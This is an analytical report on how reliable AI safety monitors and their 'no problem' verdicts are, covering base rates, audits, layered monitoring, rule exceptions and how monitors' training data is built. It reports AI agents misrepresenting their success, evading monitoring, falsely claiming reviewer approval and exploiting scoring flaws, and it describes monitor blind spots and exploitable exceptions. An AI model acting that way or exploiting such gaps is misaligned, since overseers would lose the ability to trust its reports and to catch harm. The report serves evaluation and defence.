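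Linux developers have raised the same worry about Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *False positive identification rate* (iabervon, 2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, questions the usual assumption that developers will ignore reports of bugs that don't exist. If a convincing false report leads them to change correct code, such a tool could cause more bugs than it catches. Another commenter, Paf, replied that this seemed overblown because Paf had never seen Sashiko be wrong when it firmly identified something as a bug, although its more tentative comments were less reliable. Both comments are personal impressions, and neither gives an error rate.

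iabervon's argument is easy to put into numbers. If a reviewer raises six false alarms for every real bug, and one false alarm in eight leads to a new bug, it causes 0.75 bugs for each one it finds. The six comes from Farrag's corrected results for small models if 1% of programs are faulty. The one in eight is borrowed from Imbue's single failure, so it is very rough. Still, a reviewer whose comments go straight to a fixer should probably have a higher threshold than one whose comments go to a person.

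### When a person reads the flag

Someone who reads a monitor's flags is often looking for a few real problems among many false alarms, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

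Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. This suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see the target.

The effect has also appeared among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when half the cases in a session showed cancer.

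Reading code or agents' logs is a different task, so these percentages may not apply. If the effect still occurs, a monitor can flag more problems while the monitor and its reader together catch fewer. Suppose a lower threshold raises the monitor's recall from 0.60 to 0.75, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of flagged problems that the reader recognises from 90% to 65%. Their combined recall then falls from 0.54 to 0.49.

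Alarm fatigue is a related problem, in which people respond less, or more slowly, after many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly when their patients' monitors had recently produced many such alarms. The study was observational, so differences in workload may explain part of the delay.

The evidence from computer security is mostly about the number of alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were successful attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Another 49% were hard clean cases, in which the activity correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business reason. The figures show why analysts might stop paying attention, but they don't measure how many attacks analysts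 miss as a result.

### Exceptions that accumulate

A team with too many false alarms can add an exception to stop a rule from raising alerts in a particular harmless situation. To study what happens to these exceptions over time, Dhananjeyan and U analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Many organisations contribute to these rules, and commercial and open-source security systems use them.

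One of the rules flags programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords are held. In 2021, a maintainer added a standard Windows program to the rule's list of exceptions because that program was causing false alarms. After this one-line change, the rule would no longer raise an alert if an attacker used that program to read that memory.

To find such changes, Dhananjeyan and U wrote a test that checks whether a revision adds exceptions without extending what the rule detects. Against hand-assigned labels, the test had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.91. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years.

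Maintainers were no more likely to remove an exception when its rule was the only one covering an attack technique. Many exceptions would also be easy to exploit. Of those that depended on a file's name or location, 64.1% would apply to any program with the right filename, which an attacker can choose without special access.

The incentives favour keeping exceptions. A false alarm annoys someone immediately, while a miss may never be noticed. Adding an exception is quick, but to remove one safely, a maintainer must find out why it is there and whether anything now depends on it. However, an exception may also last because it is still correct, and the study didn't count the attacks that the exceptions hid.

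Exceptions in an AI monitor could accumulate in the same way. Anthropic's August rules describe harmless uses of biology in detail, and Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. But its changes to cybersecurity safeguards have gone in both directions, with Anthropic tightening them in June and relaxing them in September.

An exemption can also last because nobody notices it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and logging for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic hadn't added this exemption to reduce false alarms, but while it was on, the classifiers raised no flags on the contractors' traffic, whether or not it contained a problem.

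Reviewing every old exception would take a long time. Dhananjeyan and U suggest starting with those that cover the most activity and that an attacker could satisfy without special access.

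## How much does a "no problem" verdict tell you?

A "no problem" verdict often provides very little information. When problems are rare, as in Axelsson's example, even a poor monitor's "no problem" verdicts are nearly all correct, so a high share of correct verdicts is almost no evidence that the monitor is good. A better measure is how much a "no problem" verdict lowers the odds of a problem. That depends mainly on recall, which is hard to measure because people rarely recheck cases a monitor has cleared.

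### How many cleared cases still contain a problem

Out of N inputs, a monitor wrongly clears π(1 − R)N problem cases and rightly clears (1 − π)(1 − F)N clean ones. The chance that a cleared case contains a problem, which statisticians call the false omission rate, is therefore

π(1 − R) / [π(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

Suppose a poor monitor catches half of all problems and flags a fifth of clean cases. If 10 of 1,000 inputs contain a problem, it clears 5 of those 10 and 792 of the 990 clean ones. Its "no problem" verdicts are then correct 99.4% of the time, only slightly more often than the 99% for a program that cleared every input without checking it.

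The share of "no problem" verdicts that are correct is even less informative when problems are rarer. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search for cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The search found four. If it had missed another forty, more than 99.9999% of its "no problem" verdicts would still have been correct.

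### How much a null verdict lowers the odds

In terms of odds, the formula becomes

odds of a problem after a null verdict = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − R) / (1 − F)]

The factor (1 − R)/(1 − F) does the same job here that R/F does in the formula for precision, and it doesn't depend on the base rate either. A factor of 0.1 divides the odds of a problem by ten. A factor of 1 means that the null verdict is worthless. Here it is for some of the monitors described earlier:

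| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Factor for a null verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 on hardware modules | 96.5% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 on hardware modules | 98.2% | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Naagarajan and Streif's failure detector | 63.2% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on hardware modules | 73.7% | 41.2% | 0.45 |
| Rajan's vulnerability detector | 82.7% | 85.0% | 1.15 |

Rajan's detector cleared vulnerable code slightly more often than repaired code, so a "no problem" verdict slightly raised the probability that the code was vulnerable. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

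GPT-4.1's flags are almost useless, but its "no problem" verdicts are about as informative as Claude Haiku's. It flags so much that a module it passes is probably fine.

If a monitor has few false alarms, 1 − F is close to 1, so a "no problem" verdict multiplies the odds of a problem by roughly the miss rate. Reducing false alarms further then makes the verdict hardly any more informative. For the verdict to divide the odds of a problem by 100, the monitor needs a recall of about 99%.

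### Anthropic's self-assessment of conversations

In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described a monitor that Anthropic had been running since June. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. Claude then states:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm;
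- how high a priority it should have for human review;
- whether Claude refused;
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

The user doesn't see any of this. It takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the whole conversation and needs to write only a few more words. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the increase at under 2%.

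On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose for the moment that these are true rates, and that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. That base rate is invented. In 10 million conversations, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
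| Flagged | 780 | 99,990 |
| Cleared | 220 | 9,899,010 |

About one in 45,000 conversations that get a null verdict is still harmful, so null verdicts are correct 99.998% of the time. Without any monitoring, assuming that every conversation is harmless would be correct 99.99% of the time. A null verdict divides the odds of harm by 4.5. A flag multiplies them by 78, even though fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. For high-priority cases, a null verdict would divide the odds by about 16 if the false-alarm rate were the same.

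How often a cleared session still contains a problem depends heavily on the base rate. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. These problems differ from users' misuse of a chatbot, and self-assessment might be better or worse at finding them. But with the same recall and false-alarm rate, and a base rate of 2%, about one in 220 cleared sessions would contain a problem.

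### Agreement with another classifier

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes. Suppose that classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations. If self-assessment finds 78% of those and none of the ones the classifier missed, its true recall is 62%. If it also finds all the missed ones, its true recall is 82%. The published figure isn't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

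The classifier's false alarms could distort the result even more. In the example above, if it catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 1,000 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. The 78% would then mostly measure how often the two monitors raise the same false alarms. The false alarms would matter much less if a large share of the test set were harmful conversations.

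There is also some reason to expect self-assessment and the stronger classifier to agree. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the stronger classifier uses the same model or the same rules, self-assessment has probably learned some of the classifier's blind spots.

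A monitor can also seem better than it is when it is checked against a weak reference. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged everything that employees had reported independently. Employees probably notice the obvious cases, so this is good evidence that the monitor catches obvious misconduct but little evidence about anything else.

Other results for self-assessment are more encouraging. In a test of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. A null verdict from the smallest model therefore lowers the odds of a problem by 15%, while one from the largest divides them by 25. Anthropic also removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and recall on the missing category barely fell. This matters because people often take a null verdict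 to cover every kind of harm, including kinds the monitor never saw in training.

Anthropic also looks at flags across conversations. Each night it groups them by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team. If an account had three harmful conversations and the monitor had an independent 22% chance of missing each, it would miss all three only 1% of the time.

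But misses are rarely independent. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, apparently among misuse that Anthropic's other tools had missed. If those tools had caught even 1% of such requests at random, they would have raised about a thousand flags. A monitor that misses one request will often miss similar ones for the same reason, so a long run of "no problem" verdicts on one account can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

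### Auditing cleared cases

The direct way to check "no problem" verdicts is to have someone carefully examine each case in a random sample of them. Usually the sample contains no problems, and the reviewer then has to work out what that proves.

Suppose a share p of the cleared cases contain a problem. The chance that n randomly chosen ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if an audit of n randomly chosen cases finds no problems, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

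Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 buggy hardware modules in Mahmud's benchmark, but the test was small. By the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/114, or 2.6%.

Rare problems require enormous samples. In the example with 10 million conversations, suppose people have checked all the flags and confirmed 780 harmful conversations. The table shows what an audit of the cleared conversations would establish if it found no harmful ones.

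| Cleared conversations audited, all clean | Highest plausible rate of harm | Missed conversations this allows | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 7% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 44% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 89% |

Finding no problems in 3,000 audited conversations doesn't rule out a rate of harmful conversations close to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the example's base rate before monitoring. The result is also consistent with a monitor that misses 93% of harmful conversations. Even the audit of 30,000 conversations, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each, would have about an even chance of finding nothing, because the true rate in this example is 1 in 45,000.

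The rule also assumes that the auditor never misses a problem. If the auditor recognises only a share a of the problems, the limit rises to 3/(an), so an auditor who catches half of them needs twice as many cases to reach the same limit. An AI auditor might recognise only a small share of the problems that the monitor missed.

A team can find more misses with the same effort by auditing more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the monitor gives each conversation a score, and 150 of the 220 missed conversations are among the 1% of cleared ones with the highest scores. An audit of 3,000 from that group should find four or five. The audit covers one in 33 of the group, so multiplying by 33 gives an estimate of roughly 150 misses. The other 70 are scattered among nearly 10 million low-scoring conversations, and a small random sample of those will almost certainly contain none. These may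 also be the worst misses, since the monitor detected nothing suspicious in them.

These limits hold only if the sample is random. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the classifiers described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful questions. Their attempts were not a random sample of what attackers will try, and many probably resembled one another, so dividing 3 by 198,000 would not give the chance that a future attacker succeeds. Anthropic's statement that testers have discovered no such jailbreak "yet" is about right.

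### Monitors in layers

Many companies use a cheap monitor to read everything and a more expensive one to check what it flags. In the system just mentioned, a probe that reads Claude's activations screens all exchanges and passes only those it flags to the stronger classifiers. A false alarm from the probe triggers a closer look, not a refusal, so Anthropic can let the probe flag more, which should raise its recall. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the whole system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests.

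However, the probe's "no problem" verdicts are final. The stronger classifiers check only the exchanges the probe flags, so they cannot catch a harmful exchange it misses. Reviewing only flagged exchanges also gives no estimate of how many harmful ones the probe missed.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for watching the company's internal agents that has four automated layers:

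1. activation probes;
2. a model that reviews activity;
3. an agent that investigates;
4. a further automated investigation.

People respond to whatever reaches the end of the review chain. OpenAI reportedly also passes a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next reviewer. This helps measure how many problems were missed, but it barely improves recall, because 95% of the missed problems still go no further.

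Under the same rule, about 495,000 of the cleared conversations among the 10 million would go to the next reviewer, including around 11 of the 220 harmful ones. If that reviewer found ten, OpenAI could multiply by 20 and estimate that the first monitor had missed about 200. If a perfect reviewer found none, the rate of harm among cleared conversations would be below about 1 in 165,000. A model can routinely read that many conversations, which no team of people could do.

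The reviewer also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, those ten correct flags would be mixed with about 495 false ones, and someone would have to separate them. If it had the same blind spots as the first monitor, it would find few of the misses, and the estimate would be too low. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which can reveal some of these shared blind spots.

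Every later stage can also miss problems. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of problem cases, an automatic filter keeps 80% of those, and a human reviewer recognises 90% of the ones that remain. The recall of the whole system is then about 65%. Companies measure recall with synthetic attacks, which are logs written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. In early 2026, Anthropic was publishing how often its monitors flagged these logs but not how often the logs reached a human reviewer, so outsiders couldn't calculate the recall of the whole system.

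Activity that no monitor reads produces no flags, so it can easily look as if it received a "no problem" verdict. When researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's monitoring system, it didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The lack of flags from those runs was therefore not evidence that they were free of problems. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

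### "I found nothing" and "there is nothing"

A "no problem" verdict means only that the monitor didn't find a problem. The probability that there isn't one depends on how likely a problem was to begin with, and how likely the monitor was to find it if it existed.

In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests aimed directly at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution. So the earlier audits missed the problem partly because they had not tested for it directly.

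Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the same inference in arguing that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. One step in the argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. This is a "no problem" verdict on a whole model. Anthropic lists reasons it might be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected.

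The report's appendix on monitoring internal use evaluates the automated monitors that read agents' logs after the event. It deals separately with monitoring during training and with controls that block actions, which is useful because high recall on one kind of traffic is weak evidence of high recall on another.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In terms of the formula, their low final probability came mainly from a low starting probability, and the null verdict contributed little. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's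 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

This is a reasonable way to reach a conclusion for now, but it won't remain so. As models become more capable, the starting probability of a problem rises, so the conclusion has to depend more on the "no problem" verdict itself.

### "I cannot tell"

Sometimes a monitor has no good basis for either verdict. Suppose a code reviewer sees only one function, and someone has removed a length check from it. The function alone doesn't show whether the program now does the check elsewhere. If the reviewer can only answer yes or no, it must either risk a false alarm or give an unsupported "no problem" verdict.

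Incomplete reading causes the same difficulty. Suppose a monitor reads 500 of an agent's 4,000 file deletions and sees nothing wrong. If one of the 4,000 is bad, the monitor has only a 12.5% chance of catching it, even if it judges every deletion it reads perfectly. Its "no problem" verdict therefore lowers the odds of a problem by only an eighth. "I cannot tell" or "no problem in the 500 deletions I read" would be more accurate.

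Allowing a monitor to abstain can make its null verdicts much more informative. In the 10 million conversations, suppose that the monitor still flags the same 780 harmful ones, but abstains on 170 of the 220 it used to miss. It also abstains on 2% of the harmless conversations. The results would be:

| Verdict | Harmful | Harmless | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 780 | 99,990 | 1 in 129 |
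| Cannot tell | 170 | 199,980 | 1 in 1,177 |
| No problem | 50 | 9,699,030 | 1 in 194,000 |

A null verdict now divides the odds of harm by 19 instead of 4.5, but 200,000 conversations need another look. If the monitor abstained at random, it would remove harmful and harmless conversations from the cleared group in the same proportion, and the null verdict would be no better than before. A monitor could also avoid every miss by abstaining on everything, so testers should report the abstention rate separately for problem cases and clean cases.

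How a test counts abstentions can change its results. Counting them as flags, as Zibaeirad and Vieira did, raises the apparent false-alarm rate, while counting them as "no problem" verdicts would hide misses among the cleared cases. Zhang and Chen's audit kept undecided functions in a separate category. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a complete dataset, but calling those functions clean would have been worse.

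### What a useful null verdict states

Readers have no way to judge a verdict that says only "no problem." After reviewing an agent's log, a monitor might better write, "I read all 4,003 entries and found no deletion outside the folder the user named. I did not check whether anyone still needed the files." This shows readers which mistake the monitor has ruled out and which it did not check for.

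The operator should add how well the monitor does on that check. A model can't work out its own recall by reasoning, so someone has to measure it on known cases. The figure is useful only with a description of those cases and their number. "Finds 95% of forbidden deletions, measured on 300 simulated logs" is much more informative than "95% accurate". The operator should also include the false-alarm rate, since recall alone would make Rajan's detector look good.

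A developer can easily overstate what a test covered. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had tested its monitoring. Its testers had tried to defeat one key component, not the full system. A reader of the original could have applied the component's results to the whole system.

The verdict should also come directly from the monitor. Zhang found coding agents that falsely claimed to have approval from review agents. Anyone who trusted those agents' summaries would have relied on a "no problem" verdict that no reviewer had given.

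### Is a monitor's confidence in a null verdict reliable?

Instead of a description, a monitor could give a probability, such as "1% chance of a problem". This would be very convenient if the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred cases with that label contained a problem.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured calibration for null verdicts in particular. Most overall measures of calibration average over flags and null verdicts, so they don't show how accurate the null verdicts are. A monitor could be well calibrated when it puts the chance of a problem at 90% and badly wrong when it puts it at 1%.

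The closest evidence comes from models that report on themselves. *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, a blog post, discusses how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking to admit misbehaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. When the model misbehaved, it confessed about 74% of the time on average. If it never confessed falsely, the absence of a confession would divide the odds of misbehaviour by about four. The confessions failed when the model hadn't detected its own error, as with an honest mistake or a confident invention. In those cases, a sincere "no problem" is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and there is no reason to expect it to sound unsure.

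The scores from Naagarajan and Streif's Mistral monitor are also discouraging. It scored only 20 transcripts below 100, and all 20 came from failed runs. Nine in ten runs failed overall, so this could be chance, but the lower scores weren't a sign of success.

Even a calibrated monitor's probabilities would need correcting for the base rate in deployment. A 5% chance of a problem on a test set where half the cases have one becomes about 1 in 190,000 in traffic where one case in 10,000 has a problem. Checking a probability that small would take hundreds of thousands of audits.

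Larger probabilities are easier to test. A team could audit a random sample of 2,000 "no problem" verdicts for which a monitor gave a 1% chance of a problem. If the monitor is calibrated, about 20 of the audited cases should contain a problem, and chance variation should usually keep the number between 11 and 29. Finding 60 would show that the monitor was overconfident.

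## How should training and test data for a monitor be built?

A team building data for a monitor has to define what counts as a problem, find clean cases, check them, choose how many to use, and decide how much to reward a correct "no problem" verdict in training. The definition comes first because a vague one makes every later label doubtful. There is fairly good evidence for writing down what is harmless as well as what is harmful, and there is a mathematical argument for testing at the rate at which problems naturally occur. The evidence is much weaker on how many checks a clean label needs and how much to reward a "no problem" verdict.

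### Write rules for harmless cases too

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how Anthropic turned written rules into training data for monitors that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block help with weapons. The rules, called a constitution, are in ordinary language. Some describe harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and others describe harmless ones, such as explaining how soap works. Anthropic gives college chemistry homework as an example of what Claude should help with.

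The training data comes from these rules in five steps:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests on every subject in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals.
4. Automatic rewriting makes the examples more varied, through translation, paraphrase and known tricks for getting past safeguards.
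5. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which it collected from contractors instead of customers.

The harmless rules for the chemical-weapons monitor include counterfeiting money and planning an assassination. These requests are harmful, but the monitor shouldn't flag them because it is meant to detect only chemical weapons. Without such examples, it could learn to flag anything sinister.

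To test what the harmless rules contributed, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the examples generated from them, but kept the contractors' pool. They compared the classifiers at fixed false-alarm limits, so a worse classifier would miss more attacks. Including the examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Removing only the harmless chemistry, only the harmful requests on other subjects, or only the everyday subjects also made the classifiers worse. This is good evidence that clean examples written for a particular monitor add something a general pool doesn't, though the classifiers without them presumably also had less training data.

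*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight monitor, applies the same idea more systematically. Each of its 29 sets of rules on harmful content includes a section on harmless requests close to the boundary. Another 17 sets describe ordinary harmless content.

### What the Constitutional Classifiers refused and cost

The first prototype's designers prioritized blocking attacks. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and would have been unusable as a product. They then greatly expanded the rules describing harmless content, reset the thresholds, and used more training data and more kinds of rewriting. When the improved method was used with the prototype's rules, its false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

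A version limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attempts to get past the safeguards, while the model alone blocked 14%.

Refusal rates differ widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test, but 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A chemist would therefore be refused much more often than the overall rate suggests.

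Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, the layered system discussed earlier. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
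| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. When they measured the older design themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. These rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the rate of mistaken refusals.

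The main gain was lower cost. Assuming the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1%. Most of the saving came from the system's structure rather than from better clean data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further, but they didn't test this.

### Where to get clean cases

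Real traffic is the most realistic source of data, and even a team that can't train on it can use it to find gaps in the rules. The team runs the monitor on this traffic, finds the harmless subjects it wrongly flags, adds them to the harmless rules and retrains. Preliminary experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggested that this reduces false alarms, and Anthropic later did something similar for Fable 5's biology classifier. But corrections based only on flagged cases can only make the monitor flag less, so the team should also examine a random sample of the traffic it cleared.

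Repaired versions of faulty items make good clean examples because they are hard to tell from the faulty originals, and matched pairs helped the Cyber-JEV models distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. However, a repaired item is only known to be free of the flaw that was fixed, and may contain others. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) therefore count a flag on patched code as a false alarm only if it names the flaw that the patch fixed. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on precision, since some of the other flaws that a model reports won't exist.

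A team can also create both versions itself. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) start with a working change to a real application and have one model either hide a vulnerability in that change or make a harmless edit of similar size. A second model reviews the result. Because the same model writes both kinds of edit, the reviewer can't succeed by recognising machine-written code. The size and number of the edits were almost no help either. A simple classifier using only those was right 52.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

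The editing model also gets a higher reward when the reviewer wrongly flags a harmless edit as suspicious, so it learns to produce clean examples that are hard to classify. This provides a steady supply of them without private data.

The third source is synthetic clean cases written from rules. They can cover subjects that rarely appear in traffic, but they may carry quirks of the model that wrote them, like the repeated $5,000 payments in AgentDrift. They can also be too close to the boundary with harmful cases, and a hard clean case is useful only if its label is right. Sharma and colleagues used automated attack methods to generate some supposedly harmless requests, then left them out of the training data for later classifiers because many were too similar to the harmful subjects and added noise.

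No study seems to have compared these three sources while holding the model and the amount of data fixed. Until one does, it makes sense to use all three and report the false-alarm rate for each.

### How much checking a clean label needs

The lower the false-alarm rate a team wants to measure, the more carefully it has to check the "clean" cases in its test set. If 2% of them contain real problems, a perfect monitor would flag those cases and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 2%. To measure a rate of 1%, the team needs a test set where well below 1% of the "clean" cases contain hidden problems.

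Suppose that 5% of unchecked cases contain a problem, and that each reviewer independently finds 60% of the problems. If the team discards every case in which a reviewer finds a problem, about 2.1% of the remaining cases still contain one after one reviewer, 0.8% after two and 0.3% after three. One reviewer would be enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 10%, but measuring a rate of 1% would take at least three.

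Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult problems, so they are not independent. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) had the same 50 pull requests examined several times from scratch. Every new pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. Three or more AI tools agreed on 41 groups of concerns that were not on the benchmark's list. Some of those may be shared false alarms, but a flag outside the list isn't enough to show that a tool was wrong.

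The overlap between two reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. If one finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, then the second reviewer found half of the first one's problems. If the second reviewer also found half of all the problems, there are about 30 in total. The two found 25 between them, so about five remain. If both tend to miss the same problems, the true number is higher.

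Passing a set of tests also doesn't prove that a program is correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models that earn a reward whenever their code passes a set of tests. Of the programs that earned the reward, 8.8% failed a stronger set. An audit confirmed that about 48% of those (plausible range 36% to 60%) were faulty, which is roughly 4% of all the programs that passed the original tests. The others failed for reasons such as a defective stronger test or a timeout, so failing a stronger test doesn't prove that a program is faulty either.

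Running an attack is a more reliable test for vulnerable code than scanning for suspicious patterns. In Pahwa and colleagues' data, an automatic scan flagged 35 of 191 changes (18%) as vulnerable even though no attack worked on them. Each attack tests for only one kind of weakness, though, so these changes might contain others.

An AI judge's decisions need to be checked too. Li and colleagues compared three judges with human decisions on 400 answers about vulnerable code. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong on one answer. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 59, mostly because it accepted answers that named roughly the right kind of flaw for the wrong reason.

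Undecided cases should stay in a separate category, as in Zhang and Chen's audit. It is usually safest to leave them out of the training data, but leaving them out of the test data makes the monitor look better, because they tend to be the difficult cases. A team can instead report a range of false-alarm rates. Suppose a monitor flags 30 of 1,000 verified clean cases and 20 of 100 undecided ones. If all the undecided cases are clean, the false-alarm rate is 50 in 1,100, or 4.5%. If the 20 flagged ones contain problems and the other 80 are clean, the rate is 30 in 1,080, or 2.8%.

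The explanations in the training data also matter. Li and colleagues tried two ways of having a stronger model write explanations to train a smaller one. When they gave the stronger model the answer in advance, the smaller model learned to report vulnerabilities that weren't in the code, and even made up catalogue numbers for them. In the second method, the stronger model worked without the answer and the team kept only its correct explanations, which roughly tripled how often the smaller model judged both versions in a pair correctly.

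### Use different mixes for training and testing

Training data can contain a much higher share of problems than real traffic does. If one case in 1,000 is a problem, a random sample of 10,000 cases from real traffic would include only about ten problems, too few for a monitor to learn what they look like. After training, the base-rate correction can lower the monitor's probabilities to suit real traffic.

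Threshold-setting and final test data should have the natural base rate, because the correction relies on assumptions that may not hold. Sharma and colleagues partly did this. They trained on synthetic data, but set their thresholds partly on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured refusals on Claude.ai traffic.

A team can test a monitor at the natural base rate without using every clean case, by sampling the clean cases and weighting the results. Suppose there are 1,000 problem cases and 999,000 clean ones. The team can keep all the problem cases and a random 1% of the clean ones (9,990), then count each sampled clean case 100 times.

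| | Cases kept | Flagged by the monitor | Weight | Estimated flags in the full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

Precision appears to be 900/1,400, or 64%, without weights, but is 900/50,900, or 1.8%, with them. Weighting doesn't change the 90% recall or the 5% false-alarm rate.

Weighting can't make up for a small number of false alarms in the sample. If the monitor had flagged only two of the kept clean cases, the estimate for the full data would be 200 false alarms and a precision of 82%. But with a count of two, the true number could by chance be anywhere from about 24 to 720, which would put the precision anywhere from 97% down to 56%.

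### What weighting showed about money-laundering detection

*AMLworld-Compact* uses weighted sampling to reduce the resources needed for testing. One of its two full test sets has 1,015,669 simulated bank transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) are illicit. The compact version keeps every illicit transaction and 2,502 legitimate ones.

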